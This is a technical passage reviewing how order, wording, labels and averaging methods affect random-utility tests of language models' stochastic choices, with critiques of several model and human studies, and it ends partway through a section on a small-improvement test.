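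Unequal weights on different orders can produce any result. In *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015) study a chooser who searches through the alternatives one by one and takes the first that is good enough. They prove that such a chooser can generate any choice probabilities if the mix of search orders can differ between menus. If every alternative is good enough, the chooser always takes the first one, so any data can be matched by putting each alternative first as often as it is chosen.

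A tester could create a cycle this way without noticing. Suppose a model always takes the first option, and the tester's script prints the three pairs as "a, b", "b, c" and "c, a". The model will choose a over b, b over c and c over a because of the order in which the script prints the options, without ever comparing the couriers.

### When shuffling gives every menu the same weights

To compare the weights for order across menus, we can treat a frame as an ordering of all the alternatives in the study, with each menu's alternatives listed in that order. The weights are equal if the tester could have produced the lists by drawing full orderings with the same probabilities for every menu.

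A uniform shuffle meets this condition. Three couriers, a, b and c, have six orderings, and a comes before b in three of them (abc, acb and cab). Drawing one of the six at random and deleting c puts a first half the time, just as shuffling the pair directly does. In general, each order of k alternatives appears in n!/k! of the n! full orderings, so shuffling each menu separately is equivalent to shuffling the whole stock and listing the menu in that order. Chang and colleagues reordered the watches at random in each request, so long and short menus had the same weights for order.

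A menu of 18 watches has 6.4 quadrillion possible orders, so nearly all of them never appear in 2,000 requests. This is not a problem if each request draws its order independently, because each answer is then an independent draw from p̄, and the bootstrap already accounts for that sampling noise.

Rotating the list requires fewer orderings than shuffling it but does not always give equal weights. A rotation moves the first option to the end and leaves the rest in sequence, so a list of 20 has only 20 rotations. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use rotations in *AnyJev Technical Report* to reduce position bias when a model sorts messages or articles into categories. That works for a single menu but can cause problems in a test that compares menus.

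Suppose a model ranks couriers a and b equally, ranks c below them, and picks whichever of a and b comes first. The pair has two rotations, "a, b" and "b, a", so the model picks courier a 50% of the time. The menu of three has the rotations "a, b, c", "b, c, a" and "c, a, b". Courier a comes before b in two of these, so the model picks courier a 67% of the time. Adding c raises the probability of a, which violates regularity. With a uniform shuffle, the model would pick courier a 50% of the time from both menus and would pass the test.

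Shuffling the order of the options balances only their order. If a script switches from sentences to a table when the list gets long, the layouts still have different weights in different menus.

### Position effects that depend on the length of the list

Even with equal weights, the mixture result applies only if the choices under each frame fit a RUM. Position effects can break this condition, and then shuffling may not help.

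Suppose a model ranks the couriers b > c > a and always follows this ranking in pairs, whichever courier is listed first. In a list of three, it picks the courier listed third half the time and follows its ranking the other half. The tester shuffles every list.

The model never chooses a from ab. From abc, it chooses whichever option is listed third half the time, and a is third in one list out of three, so it chooses a with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. It chooses c with the same probability and b with probability 2/3. Adding c raises the probability of a from 0 to 1/6, which breaks regularity.

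The weights did not cause this violation. Even if the tester always listed a last, the probability of a would rise from 0 in the pairs to 1/2 in the menu of three. Shuffling spreads the habit of taking the third option evenly over the three couriers, but pairs have no third option, so the pair probabilities have no matching effect.

Stopping early has a similar effect. In *A model of stochastic choice from lists*, the chooser goes through a list until she has seen k alternatives and chooses from those. Suppose a language model ranks the couriers a > b > c but considers only the first two on the list. When the list contains only a and b, it always picks a. In a shuffled list of all three, the first two are equally likely to be a and b, a and c, or b and c, and in the last case the model picks b. Adding c, the worst courier, therefore raises the probability of b from 0 to 1/3, even though the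 model's ranking stays the same.

Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, consider a chooser who always makes the same choice from the same list, though the order of the options can affect that choice. The order varies at random. They prove that the pooled choices satisfy regularity under every possible distribution of orders if and only if removing an unchosen option from a list never changes the choice.

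If *a* wins from a long list and the chooser obeys the rule, *a* still wins after the tester deletes other options one at a time. So *a* wins from the smaller menu in every ordering where it wins from the larger one, and its pooled probability can't be higher in the larger menu. If the chooser breaks the rule for some list, a tester who used only that order would record a violation.

Rubinstein and Salant also show that choosers who obey the rule have a ranking, possibly with ties, and use position only to break ties. When options tie for best, these choosers take the first or the last, consistently for each group of tied options. The model that took whichever of a and b came first is an example. For such a chooser, each ordering of the alternatives turns the ranking into a strict one. By the mixture result, the pooled data then satisfy every restriction of a RUM, not just regularity, as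 long as the weights are equal.

Position effects that do more than break ties may well depend on the length of the list. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with one place left, seven arbitrarily numbered finalists and time to read only three of them. The first paper was selected by 79% of the students, the fourth, in the middle of the list, by 39%, the fifth by 14% and the seventh by 34%. Rubinstein and Salant suggest that more people would read the fifth paper if it were in the middle of a list of nine, so adding two papers could raise its chance of being published. This is an extrapolation, because the survey covered only a list of seven.

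Language models have also shown large position effects. Most studies of these effects on preferences used a single list length, so it remains unclear how the effects change as options are added.

### Failures that disappear in the average

Shuffling can also turn a failure into a pass. If the options are shuffled uniformly, a language model that always takes the first one will choose each courier half the time from pairs and a third of the time from menus of three. These uniform choices fit a random utility model, so the language model passes.

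If a tester measures irrationality by the distance from the nearest RUM, a model that ignores the couriers completely scores better (zero) than one that compares them carefully but is slightly inconsistent.

Aguiar and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. If the mix of search orders is the same for every menu, the choices of someone who takes the first alternative that is good enough always fit a RUM. Such a chooser can also reproduce any RUM. For example, on every menu, a chooser with the ranking a > b > c picks the same alternative as one who searches in the order a, b, c and accepts the first one they meet. Without a record of the order in each request, we can't tell random preferences from random lists using pooled choices.

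Shuffling can hide a failure even when the model's position habit depends on the length of the list. Suppose a model takes the first option from pairs and the last option from menus of three. If couriers are always listed in the order a, b, c, it picks b from bc and c from abc. Adding a raises the probability of c from 0 to 1, so the test rejects random utility. If the lists are shuffled, the pooled choices are uniform again and the model passes.

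A tester can expose such habits by holding an option's position fixed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the correct answer to every multiple-choice question under one letter, repeats the test with other letters, and compares the model's results. Preferences have no correct answer, but a tester can still list courier a first in one set of requests and last in another.

Pooling over wordings can hide cycles that run in opposite directions, just as pooling over time did for the person who reversed every choice halfway through a session. Suppose a model always chooses a over b, b over c and c over a under one wording, and always makes the opposite choices under another. It fails the test under each wording, but if the two wordings are pooled with equal weight, each option is chosen half the time in every pair and the model passes.

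The weights don't have to be equal. If the first wording has weight w, the three pooled probabilities add up to 3w, so the data fit a RUM whenever w is between one third and two thirds.

Economists have built models in which random choices may be mixtures of behaviour that isn't rational. In *Progressive Random Choice*, Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu (2021) describe a chooser who randomises over several types of behaviour. A type may follow a single ranking, but it may also reflect limited attention or loss aversion.

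Pooling sometimes leaves the tester with nothing to test. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, consider a shop that always offers the same products but changes which of them carry a mark such as "best-seller". In their model, a mark can raise the value of the marked product to a consumer, but it never affects the value of the others. They give this hypothetical example:

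| Marked products | Share choosing a |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| b only | 45% |
| c only | 45% |
| b and c | 10% |

No population of sensible consumers who like marked products could produce these figures, although they look plausible. Marking only b draws 25% of consumers away from a, and so does marking only c. A consumer who chooses a in both cases will also choose it when b and c are both marked, because each mark affects only its own product. Marking both can therefore draw away at most 50% of consumers, which would leave at least 20% for a, but the observed share is 10%.

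If the shop used the four arrangements equally often and recorded only its overall sales, a's share would be 42.5%. Any single share from a single menu is consistent with some RUM, so the pooled figure can't test random utility. Recording the frame makes a test possible even though the menu never changes, but only if we assume that marks work as described in the model.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

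When a model's probabilities are available directly, a tester can also average the log-odds across the two orders of a pair, as Buchanan and Foster did to correct their portfolio choices. This can give a very different result from averaging the probabilities.

Suppose a model's scores favour courier a over courier b by 2, and coming first is worth an extra 5.

| | a first | a second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
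| Log-odds of a against b | 7 | −3 | 2 |
| Probability of a | 0.999 | 0.047 | 0.52 |

Averaging the probabilities gives 0.52, which suggests that the model has almost no preference between the couriers. But the average log-odds are 2, so the model would choose option a with probability 0.88 if position had no effect.

The first method loses so much information because probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0. When a comes first, the position effect already makes the model likely to choose it, so a strong preference for a can hardly raise the probability further. As the position effect grows, the average probability approaches 0.5 whatever the model's preference between the couriers. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that when position bias is much larger than the difference between two options, averaging over their orders makes the choices look random.

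In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) average the probabilities from both orders when a language model compares two texts, and describe this as eliminating positional bias. Averaging removes the contradiction between the two orders, because the averaged probabilities of the two texts add up to 1. But the average of 0.52 still depends on the size of the position effect. If coming first were worth 1 instead of 5, the average would be 0.84.

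Shuffling and pooling presentations can change the result of a random utility test. Suppose the model favours a over b, b over c and c over a, each by 2 in log-odds. With log-odds averaging, each of the three probabilities is 0.88 and their sum is 2.64, above the maximum of 2 that a random utility model allows. With probability averaging and a position effect of 5 in log-odds, the sum is only 1.57, so the cycle passes the test. Any position effect above about 2.65 would hide this cycle. Averaging probabilities over shuffled presentations flattens them much as a high sampling temperature does.

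Averaging log-odds can also prevent a false rejection. Suppose couriers a and c have a score of 0, courier b has a score of 3, and being listed third adds 5 to a courier's score. Pairs have no third place, so the model picks a from ab 4.7% of the time. In shuffled lists of three, the probability of a is 88% when a comes third and under 1% otherwise, so the pooled probability is 29%. This is higher than the 4.7% from the pair, which violates regularity even though the couriers' own scores are the same in every menu. Averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 4.5% for a from abc, which is below 4.7% and so satisfies regularity.

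Zhang and colleagues prove that this correction is exact for lists of any length if position effects add to the scores. Let option i have a score of c_i, and let position j add b_j. In a given list, the logarithm of an option's probability is c_i + b_j minus a constant shared by all options in that list. Over a full set of rotations, every option appears in every position once, so the position terms have the same average for each option. They cancel when the tester compares two options, leaving only the difference in c.

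The evidence suggests real position effects are only roughly additive. Zhang and colleagues gave eleven open-weight models two classification tasks with 20 options each. Reversing the list changed about 33% of the answers in both tasks. After averaging the log-probabilities over all 20 rotations, reversing the list still changed 14% of the answers in one task and 18% in the other. If the effects were additive, it would have changed none. One possible reason is that the model reads all the options together, and rotations keep most options next to the same neighbours.

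On a task with two options, the share of changed answers fell from 18% to zero. This was guaranteed because a pair has only two orders and reversing the list swaps them, so it is not evidence that the effects were additive.

Answers can become more consistent across orders without reflecting the model's judgement more accurately. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) mentions earlier work in which averaging each order with its reverse made answers more stable, partly because models settled on the same wrong option.

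Log-odds averaging has another drawback for a random utility test, because the mixture result does not apply to it. Suppose a model chooses between pairs under two wordings. Under the first, a beats b 99.9% of the time, while b against c and c against a are even. Under the second, b beats c 99.9% of the time, and the other two pairs are even. The sum of p(a over b), p(b over c) and p(c over a) is 1.999 under each wording, below the limit of 2, so both fit a RUM. Averaging the probabilities gives 1.999 again. But averaging the log-odds gives 0.97 for a over b, 0.97 for b over c and 0.50 for c over a. These sum to 2.44, so the test rejects the pooled data.

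The better method depends on what the tester wants to know. If a shopping agent will see the two couriers in random order, it will choose courier a 52% of the time, and a test of its behaviour should use that figure. The 0.88 figure describes the scores behind the choices, provided position effects are additive.

Log-odds are also hard to estimate from sampled answers. In the example with a gap of 2 and a position effect of 5, the model picks b less than once in 1,000 answers when a comes first. A tester who collects 2,000 answers in that order has about a one-in-six chance of never seeing b, which would make the estimated log-odds infinite. Adding a small number to each count keeps the estimate finite, but the average then depends on which number the tester chose.

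## Have language models failed random utility tests, and does framing explain the failures?

In the Apple Watch study by Chang and colleagues, two current language models failed a test of the full random utility model (RUM). The researchers shuffled the watches before every request, which rules out some, but not all, explanations based on list order. Other studies have looked for cycles in models' pairwise choices. One found cycles almost everywhere, but it rejects a narrower hypothesis than random utility.

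### Two models and 18 watches

The watch study covered all 153 pairs of watches, all 816 sets of three, and a random 3% of the larger menus, for a total of 8,807 menus. With 2,000 requests per menu, each model made about 17.6 million choices. Chang and colleagues picked GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash because both were fairly advanced and cheap to run.

The prompt also tells the model that it is not an assistant or adviser. The two options in the sample menu are a 46mm Series 11 in jet black for $329 and a 42mm Series 11 in rose gold for $299.

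| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest RUM | 13.39 | 7.22 |
| 95% confidence interval | 11.94 to 14.84 | 5.45 to 8.99 |
| p-value | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The p-values come from 10,000 bootstrap samples, so a p-value that rounds to 0.000 means that fewer than five samples counted against rejection. When the software could not make a comparison accurately enough, Chang and colleagues counted it against rejection, so numerical error can't have produced these results.

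If the true choice probabilities fitted a RUM, the observed frequencies could be no further from the nearest RUM than from the true probabilities. Sampling error therefore limits how large the distance to the nearest RUM can get by chance. Chang and colleagues estimate that limit with the bootstrap and use it as the half-width of the confidence interval. It is about 1.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.8 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the observed distances are several times larger.

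A distance of 13.39, which adds up errors over 8,807 menus, is about what one would get if the best-fitting RUM put 10 percentage points of probability on the wrong watch in every menu. The equivalent figure for DeepSeek V4 Flash is about 5 points. These errors are substantial, so the rejections aren't just a result of the large sample.

Chang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek V4 Flash departs less from stochastic rationality. The two 95% intervals don't overlap, and the chance that either one misses its true value is at most 10%, so the difference is significant at the 10% level.

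But the intervals also suggest that DeepSeek V4 Flash simply chose more randomly. For one menu with 2,000 answers, the expected squared sampling error is

(1 − Σ p(x|A)²) / 2000,

where the sum runs over the watches in menu A. The expression in brackets is the chance that two answers to the same menu differ. Working back from the half-widths, and assuming that the bootstrap redraws 2,000 answers for each menu, this chance averages about 47% for GPT-6 Luna and 70% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Flatter probabilities usually lie closer to a RUM, as the temperature examples showed. The smaller distance could therefore reflect noisier answers and not more consistent scores. Chang and colleagues' account of the experiment doesn't give the sampling temperature.

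They present the study mainly to illustrate their algorithms. Each test took about two minutes, whereas the older methods had not finished after 24 hours. They don't examine which menus or watches caused the rejection, or whether it would hold under a different prompt.

### What shuffling the watches rules out

A uniform shuffle makes every order equally likely in both long and short menus, so the rejection can't come from a script that happened to list one watch first more often in some menus than in others. It also can't come from choices that fit a random utility model (RUM) under every order, because an equal-weight mixture of RUMs is also a RUM.

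Shuffling the options does not rule out position effects that change with the length of the list. For example, a model might tend to pick the third option, which does not exist in a pair. How strong would this tendency have to be to explain the results?

Suppose that a model usually chooses according to a fixed RUM, but with probability q it ignores the watches and picks a position. After shuffling, those careless answers fall evenly on all the watches in the menu. Uniform choice fits a RUM, so the model would pass if q were the same for every menu. If q varies, we can compare the model with a RUM that uses the average value of q throughout. On any one menu, the distance between the two is at most the difference between q and its average. Over all the menus, the total distance is therefore at most

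√8807 × (standard deviation of q across menus).

The standard deviation of q would have to be at least 14 percentage points to produce a distance of 13.39, and at least 8 points to produce 7.22. About two thirds of the menus had between 7 and 11 watches, so q would have to change a lot over a fairly narrow range of lengths. Even under the most favourable assumptions, a jump from 0% on lists of up to nine watches to 30% on longer lists would only just be enough to produce GPT-6 Luna's distance.

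Careless picking by position is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on its own, at least for GPT-6 Luna. The calculation does not cover position effects that depend on which watches are listed. A model might compare only the first few watches carefully, or judge each watch against the one listed before it. Either behavior could violate the random utility restrictions in shuffled data, and Chang and colleagues don't report how choices varied with position.

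They also don't report varying the wording. Every description follows the same pattern, and the number "1" always belongs to the first watch. The rejection therefore can't result from pooling several wordings, but it might be specific to this prompt, which forbids ties and so requires the model to choose between options it may consider equal.

The remaining explanation is that the menu itself affects how the models value the watches. A $329 watch may look expensive next to one at $299 and cheap on a list where most cost more. That would be a real failure of random utility if the watches are the same alternatives in both menus. Chang and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation but don't rule out the others.

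### Cycles in jokes, dilemmas and city sizes

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, varied the presentation much more, but they used only pairs. They tested seven open-weight models, including GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, on four questions:

- Which of two jokes is funnier?
- Which of two people should a runaway car kill?
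- Which of two American cities has more inhabitants?
- Which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life?

Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. Each model compared every pair in both orders and under four system prompts (the instructions that come before the question). Two of the system prompts gave the model a role. The instruction had two phrasings, such as "Select the funnier one" and "Determine which joke is funnier". Random letters served as labels.

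In one of the resulting cycles, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues measured such inconsistencies by how far choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. They ordered the items by their average share of wins against the other 49. For every three items i, j and k in that order, the shortfall is

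max(0, max(p(i over j), p(j over k)) − p(i over k)).

Sampling error produces some shortfall even for a perfectly consistent chooser. To find out how much, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that converts the difference between two items' average win shares into a choice probability. The curve can have any shape, as long as it passes through 50% at zero and never falls as the difference grows. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve and compared the average shortfalls with the observed one. (The win shares stand in for the items' unknown scores. Their justification for this is an approximation that works best when the scores are close together.)

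In the pooled data, nearly all combinations of model and task had a larger shortfall than the simulations. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The shortfall still exceeded the simulated one in all eight conditions for every model and task in their appendix table, which lists 27 of the 28 combinations. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city sizes to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The main text gives p below 0.01 for these tests, while the appendix gives p of at most 0.05, with most at 0.001.

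### One noisy ranking or a mixture of rankings?

Not all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, although Chawla and colleagues write that they do. The property holds for the models they go on to describe, in which each item has one fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) calls these models "Fechnerian" and treats them as a special case of random utility.

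A mixture of rankings doesn't require such a fixed score. For example, the earlier mixture of three equally weighted rankings is a RUM, but its majority choices form a cycle and it has a shortfall of 1/3.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) raises a similar issue for experiments that pool different people's choices. Standard models assume that choices are more random when two options are closer in value. Pooled choices can violate these models merely because people have different tastes, even if no comparison is harder than another.

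Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is also a random utility model (RUM). They propose that a language model contains several rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. In their mixture model, each component has its own scores. When a component is active, the model flips a fair coin with some fixed probability and otherwise chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, which is the logit model for pairs. A uniform distribution over rankings reproduces the coin flips, and the logit model is a RUM. Mixing RUMs in fixed proportions gives another RUM.

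The study therefore rejects a single utility with independent noise, but some other random utility model might still fit. The existing data would allow a partial test of this. If p(a over b) + p(b over c) + p(c over a) were clearly above 2 for some three items, after allowing for the number of triples checked, no mixture of rankings could explain the choices.

The evidence for the mixture is uneven. Chawla and colleagues fitted it to four fifths of the pairs in each task and used it to predict the choices on the rest. Its predictions matched or beat those of single-ranking models in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. But in nine of the 28 combinations, including OLMo 3 on half-lives, the fitted mixture put nearly all its weight on one component. A single component satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so the fitted mixture does not explain OLMo 3's violation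 on half-lives, where the excess shortfall was 7.7 percentage points.

The factual tasks also show that cycles needn't involve preferences. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the mixture places Denver third among the 50 cities in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the component with the most weight. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. The model seems to have inconsistent beliefs about Denver's size, and similar factual confusion could affect choices that look like matters of taste.

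Buchanan and Foster tested a still narrower hypothesis, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so the failures in their portfolio study are also compatible with a RUM.

### Do order, wording or labels cause the cycles?

The violations persist when the wording and order are fixed, so pooling over different wordings and orders can't be their only cause. Order may still contribute, because a position effect can break strong stochastic transitivity even when the order is fixed.

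Take three jokes, x, y and z, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a model that adds 0.8 to the score of whichever joke comes first. In Chawla and colleagues' fixed-order tests, the order follows the items' index numbers. If z has the lowest number and y the highest, z comes before both of the others, and x comes before y. The choice probabilities are then:

| Pair | Gap with fixed order | Probability | Average over both orders |
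|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| y over z | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| x over z | 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

With the fixed order, x should beat z at least 86% of the time but does so only 77%. The model has one consistent set of scores, and the violation comes entirely from the position bonus.

Averaging over both orders removes the violation for any three scores and any constant bonus, because the average probability still rises with the difference between the two scores in a pair. Chawla and colleagues also rejected their null in the pooled data, which contain both orders in equal numbers apart from discarded replies. A constant position bonus can therefore explain the fixed-order results but not the pooled ones. A position effect that differs between pairs could explain both.

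The labels are a more serious problem. According to the published algorithm, the researchers drew two random letters for each pair of items and kept each letter attached to the same item through all the wordings and both orders. If a model is more likely to choose some letters than others, one item in each pair has an advantage that neither fixing the order nor averaging over both orders removes.

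For example, a model might rate three jokes as equally funny but, when choosing between two, pick the one whose label comes earlier in the alphabet 80% of the time. Suppose the labels are A and M for jokes x and y, C and T for y and z, and B and R for z and x. The model then chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each 80% of the time. These choices violate both strong stochastic transitivity and random utility, because the three probabilities add up to 2.4 and random utility allows at most 2.

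Here too, the frames have unequal weights. The letters are random, but they are drawn only once per pair, so label effects don't average out within a pair. Chawla and colleagues mention that their test could be repeated with fixed labels, but they focus on wording and order. The studies discussed earlier found that labels had little effect in a few other models, so label preferences may not account for much here. Drawing new letters for every request would have removed this uncertainty with little extra effort.

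Some components of the mixture might also correspond to different prompts, because the mixture model has no term for the system prompt or the order. If a language model ranked jokes one way in the role of a comedian and another way under the plain instruction, the pooled data would look like a mixture of two rankings. This explanation would be much less likely if the same components appeared under each prompt.

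The four prompts may also not all pose the same choice problem. One tells the model that it is a professional comedian "with refined taste in humor", and a professional might reasonably judge jokes by different standards from a general audience. The two versions without a role differ only in phrases such as "select the funnier one", so they are easier to defend as frames of the same problem.

### Llama 2 and 3

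An earlier study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), found far fewer failures. It tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, from 2023 and 2024. Five were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and five were trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations.

The models chose between gambles, each with a prize and a chance of winning it. The gambles came in five sets of five, based on experiments with people. Song and colleagues separately tested weak stochastic transitivity, under which the majority choices can't form a cycle, and a mixture of transitive rankings, which for pairs is exactly the random utility model.

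Song and colleagues used *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The alternative hypothesis was an unrestricted model that allows any choice probabilities. They counted a failure when the data favoured the unrestricted model by a factor of more than about 3. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were failures, ten of them against the mixture of rankings. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, including seven from the 8B version of Llama 3 Instruct.

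Song and colleagues treated number formats and order differently. They wrote the prizes in three ways, such as "5.00" and "$5.00", and the chances as fractions or percentages. They analysed the six resulting formats separately, so no test mixed formats. Six of the 11 failures occurred with dollar signs and percentages. This suggests format may matter, but 11 failures are too few to say much about any one format.

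Each model answered every pair of gambles ten times in each order, and the 20 answers per pair were pooled. A model that always replied "1" would therefore choose each gamble in a pair exactly ten times.

Such a model would do very well on this test. With five gambles, only about 5% of all possible sets of pair probabilities fit a mixture of rankings. Among hypotheses that fit the data, stricter ones get higher Bayes factors, so the mixture's factor against the unrestricted model can reach about 20. Even splits lie well inside the region that the mixture allows, so they would bring the factor close to that maximum. Weak stochastic transitivity would get a factor of only about 1, because with even splits each majority is as likely to go one way as the other.

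The base models' choices consistently supported the mixture of rankings over weak stochastic transitivity. One would expect this result both from models with coherent but variable preferences and from models that answered by position, and the pooled results can't distinguish between the two.

The answers were also less independent than the analysis assumes. Song and colleagues used the same ten seeds for every prompt, and their appendix lists one seed twice. A seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling, so if that list is accurate, one of the ten answers to each prompt was a copy of another.

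### The same question asked of people

*Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2020) is the human study closest to the watch experiment. It offered 141 people five lotteries adapted from ones Amos Tversky had designed to produce cycles in a 1969 experiment. Each person chose six times from each of the 26 possible menus of two or more lotteries, so the data could reveal a violation of any of the Block–Marschak inequalities.

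McCausland and colleagues took precautions that a study of people needs. They mixed in 40 choices between other lotteries to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end, the computer drew one of the 156 main choices at random and the participant played the chosen lottery for real money, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

The researchers also controlled position. In menus of two and three, each lottery appeared equally often in each place. For menus of four and five, they drew six random arrangements in advance and used them for all participants. The layout still changed with menu size, since menus of two and three appeared in one row and menus of four in a square. Layout effects could therefore be mistaken for menu effects, just as the effects of switching from sentences to tables could be when testing a language model.

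The Bayes factor for each person is the probability that random utility holds after seeing the data, divided by the probability before. The prior probability was about 6%, so the factor could not exceed about 17, however consistent the person was. The data favoured random utility for 115 of the 141 people, but for 93 of them the factor was below 2.7, which is very weak evidence. Four people's choices gave strong evidence against random utility, with factors of at least 50 to 1. Together, the data strongly supported the claim that a large majority of participants, but not all, satisfied random utility.

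This doesn't show that people choose more coherently than GPT-6 Luna. The standard error of a choice share near 50% is about 20 percentage points with six choices per menu and about 1 point with 2,000, so errors of the size found in the watch study would be very hard to detect in one person's 156 choices. Watches and lotteries are also different kinds of alternatives, and a menu of 12 watches allows inconsistencies that a menu of five lotteries doesn't.

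McCausland and colleagues tested whether each person's choices were independent and had constant probabilities. Twelve people had p-values below 0.05, compared with about seven expected by chance. In all ten pairs, one participant chose the same lottery for a while and then switched to the other for the rest of the session. A fixed mixture of the two periods could still fit a random utility model, so they argue that even in such cases a rejection would point to some effect of context.

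McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, later extended the approach to 32 kinds of alternatives, including fine art, travel itineraries and pizza toppings. Their experiment tests the choice probabilities of a population rather than an individual. Testing language models on a similar range of topics would help show whether their failures are specific to watches.

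### The null hypotheses compared

The table lists each study's *null hypothesis* (the claim the researchers tried to reject), the frames they varied or held fixed, and the conclusion the design supports.

| Study | Null hypothesis | Frames varied | Frames fixed | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | One RUM generates the choices from every menu | Order, shuffled and pooled | Wording, numbering, layout | No RUM fits either model's pooled choices under this prompt; some position effects remain possible causes |
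| Chawla and colleagues | Each item has one score, with independent and identical noise | Order and four wordings, pooled and then separate; letters differ between pairs | Layout; the letters within each pair | One noisy ranking does not fit; a RUM might; label effects remain a possible cause |
| Song and colleagues | A mixture of rankings generates choices between pairs; separately, majority choices form no cycle | Order, pooled; six number formats, separate | Question, numbering | Clear failures were rare in these older models, but answering by position could also produce a pass |
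| Buchanan and Foster | A third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | Order, with a correction; wording, in separate runs | Wording within each run | The logit model with fixed scores fails to varying degrees; a RUM might fit |
| McCausland and colleagues (people) | One RUM generates each person's choices from every menu | Position, balanced in small menus | Pictures of the lotteries, question | A RUM is compatible with most people's choices, and four people's choices give strong evidence against it |

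## Does a choice that changes with presentation show that there is no preference?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to receive $3,000 or a car. The model answered "A" whether the money or the car came first. In both orders, it chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000.

A choice *flips* if swapping the two options changes which one the model is most likely to pick. A flip could mean that the model has no preference, but there are other possible explanations. The model may be indifferent, which is itself an attitude to the two options. It may value an option more when that option comes first. It may have several stable rankings, with the prompt determining which one it uses. Or its answer may depend on the prompt's surface features rather than the content of the options.

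### Flips as ties

Mazeika and colleagues think that GPT-4o was indifferent between $3,000 and the car. Their prompt allows only "A" or "B", so a model that rates two options equally can't report a tie. It could pick at random or use the same letter for every tie. In the second case, combining the answers from both orders gives a 50–50 split, which is how a random utility model represents indifference.

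In a sample of comparisons where the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". Each model tended to favour the same letter across comparisons, as it would if it were using that letter to indicate a tie.

For their main evidence, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a *Thurstonian model*, in which every outcome has a utility drawn from its own normal distribution, to each language model's choices. They then used it to predict comparisons they had held back. The predictions were markedly better when the data averaged both orders of the options, which they call strong evidence that order effects reflect neutrality.

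Averaging over both orders would improve the predictions whatever caused the flips. The Thurstonian model has no term for position, so it can't predict an answer that depends on position. Suppose a language model's choice flips on 30% of pairs when the order is reversed, and the tester records each pair in one random order. The recorded winner of each of those pairs is random, so even someone who knew the language model's utilities perfectly would predict it only half the time, and overall accuracy can't exceed 85%. Averaging both orders removes this randomness equally well whether the language model has a weak preference or none.

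*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) examines what a learner infers about someone who is undecided but has to answer. Some ways of answering under pressure distort the learner's estimates, but 50–50 answers distort them in neither direction. Converting choices that flip with presentation into 50–50 splits could therefore improve a utility model even if the chooser is undecided rather than indifferent.

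### How a flip can hide a preference

Let d be the gap in utility between options a and b, measured in log-odds and positive if the model prefers a. Let q be the *position premium*, the amount that coming first adds to an option's score. The log-odds of choosing a are d + q when a comes first and d − q when it comes second. The most likely choice flips exactly when these have opposite signs:

(d + q)(d − q) < 0, which means d² < q², or |d| < |q|.

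A flip therefore limits how strong the preference can be, but doesn't show that it is zero.

The car example is consistent with a substantial preference. Suppose that each doubling of a sum of money adds the same amount to its score, and that the premium is the same in all three comparisons. The car's score must then be closer to the score of $3,000 than to those of $1,000 or $10,000, which puts the car's value between about $1,730 and $5,480. If the car is worth $5,000 to GPT-4o, the model prefers it to $3,000 and still answers "A" in both orders.

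The placebo menus in the portfolio study can't distinguish a tie from a hidden preference. When the two portfolios were identical, most of the models nearly always chose the same letter, which is how Mazeika and colleagues describe models responding to ties. But when d is zero, a premium of any size produces the same answers.

Two other results from Buchanan and Foster count against the idea that models signal a tie by always choosing the same letter. Order decided 14% of the open-weight models' choices between return and risk, where exact ties should be rare. Qwen 3 8B also favoured the first position on one set of menus and the second on others.

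### The small-improvement test

If two options are exactly equal, any improvement to one should make it the better option. A tester can use this to check a suspected tie. Suppose a model's choice between couriers a and b flips with their order. The tester takes 10p off the price of a and compares this cheaper version, a⁺, with b in both orders. If the model treated a and b as equal and used position only to break ties, it should now choose a⁺ every time.

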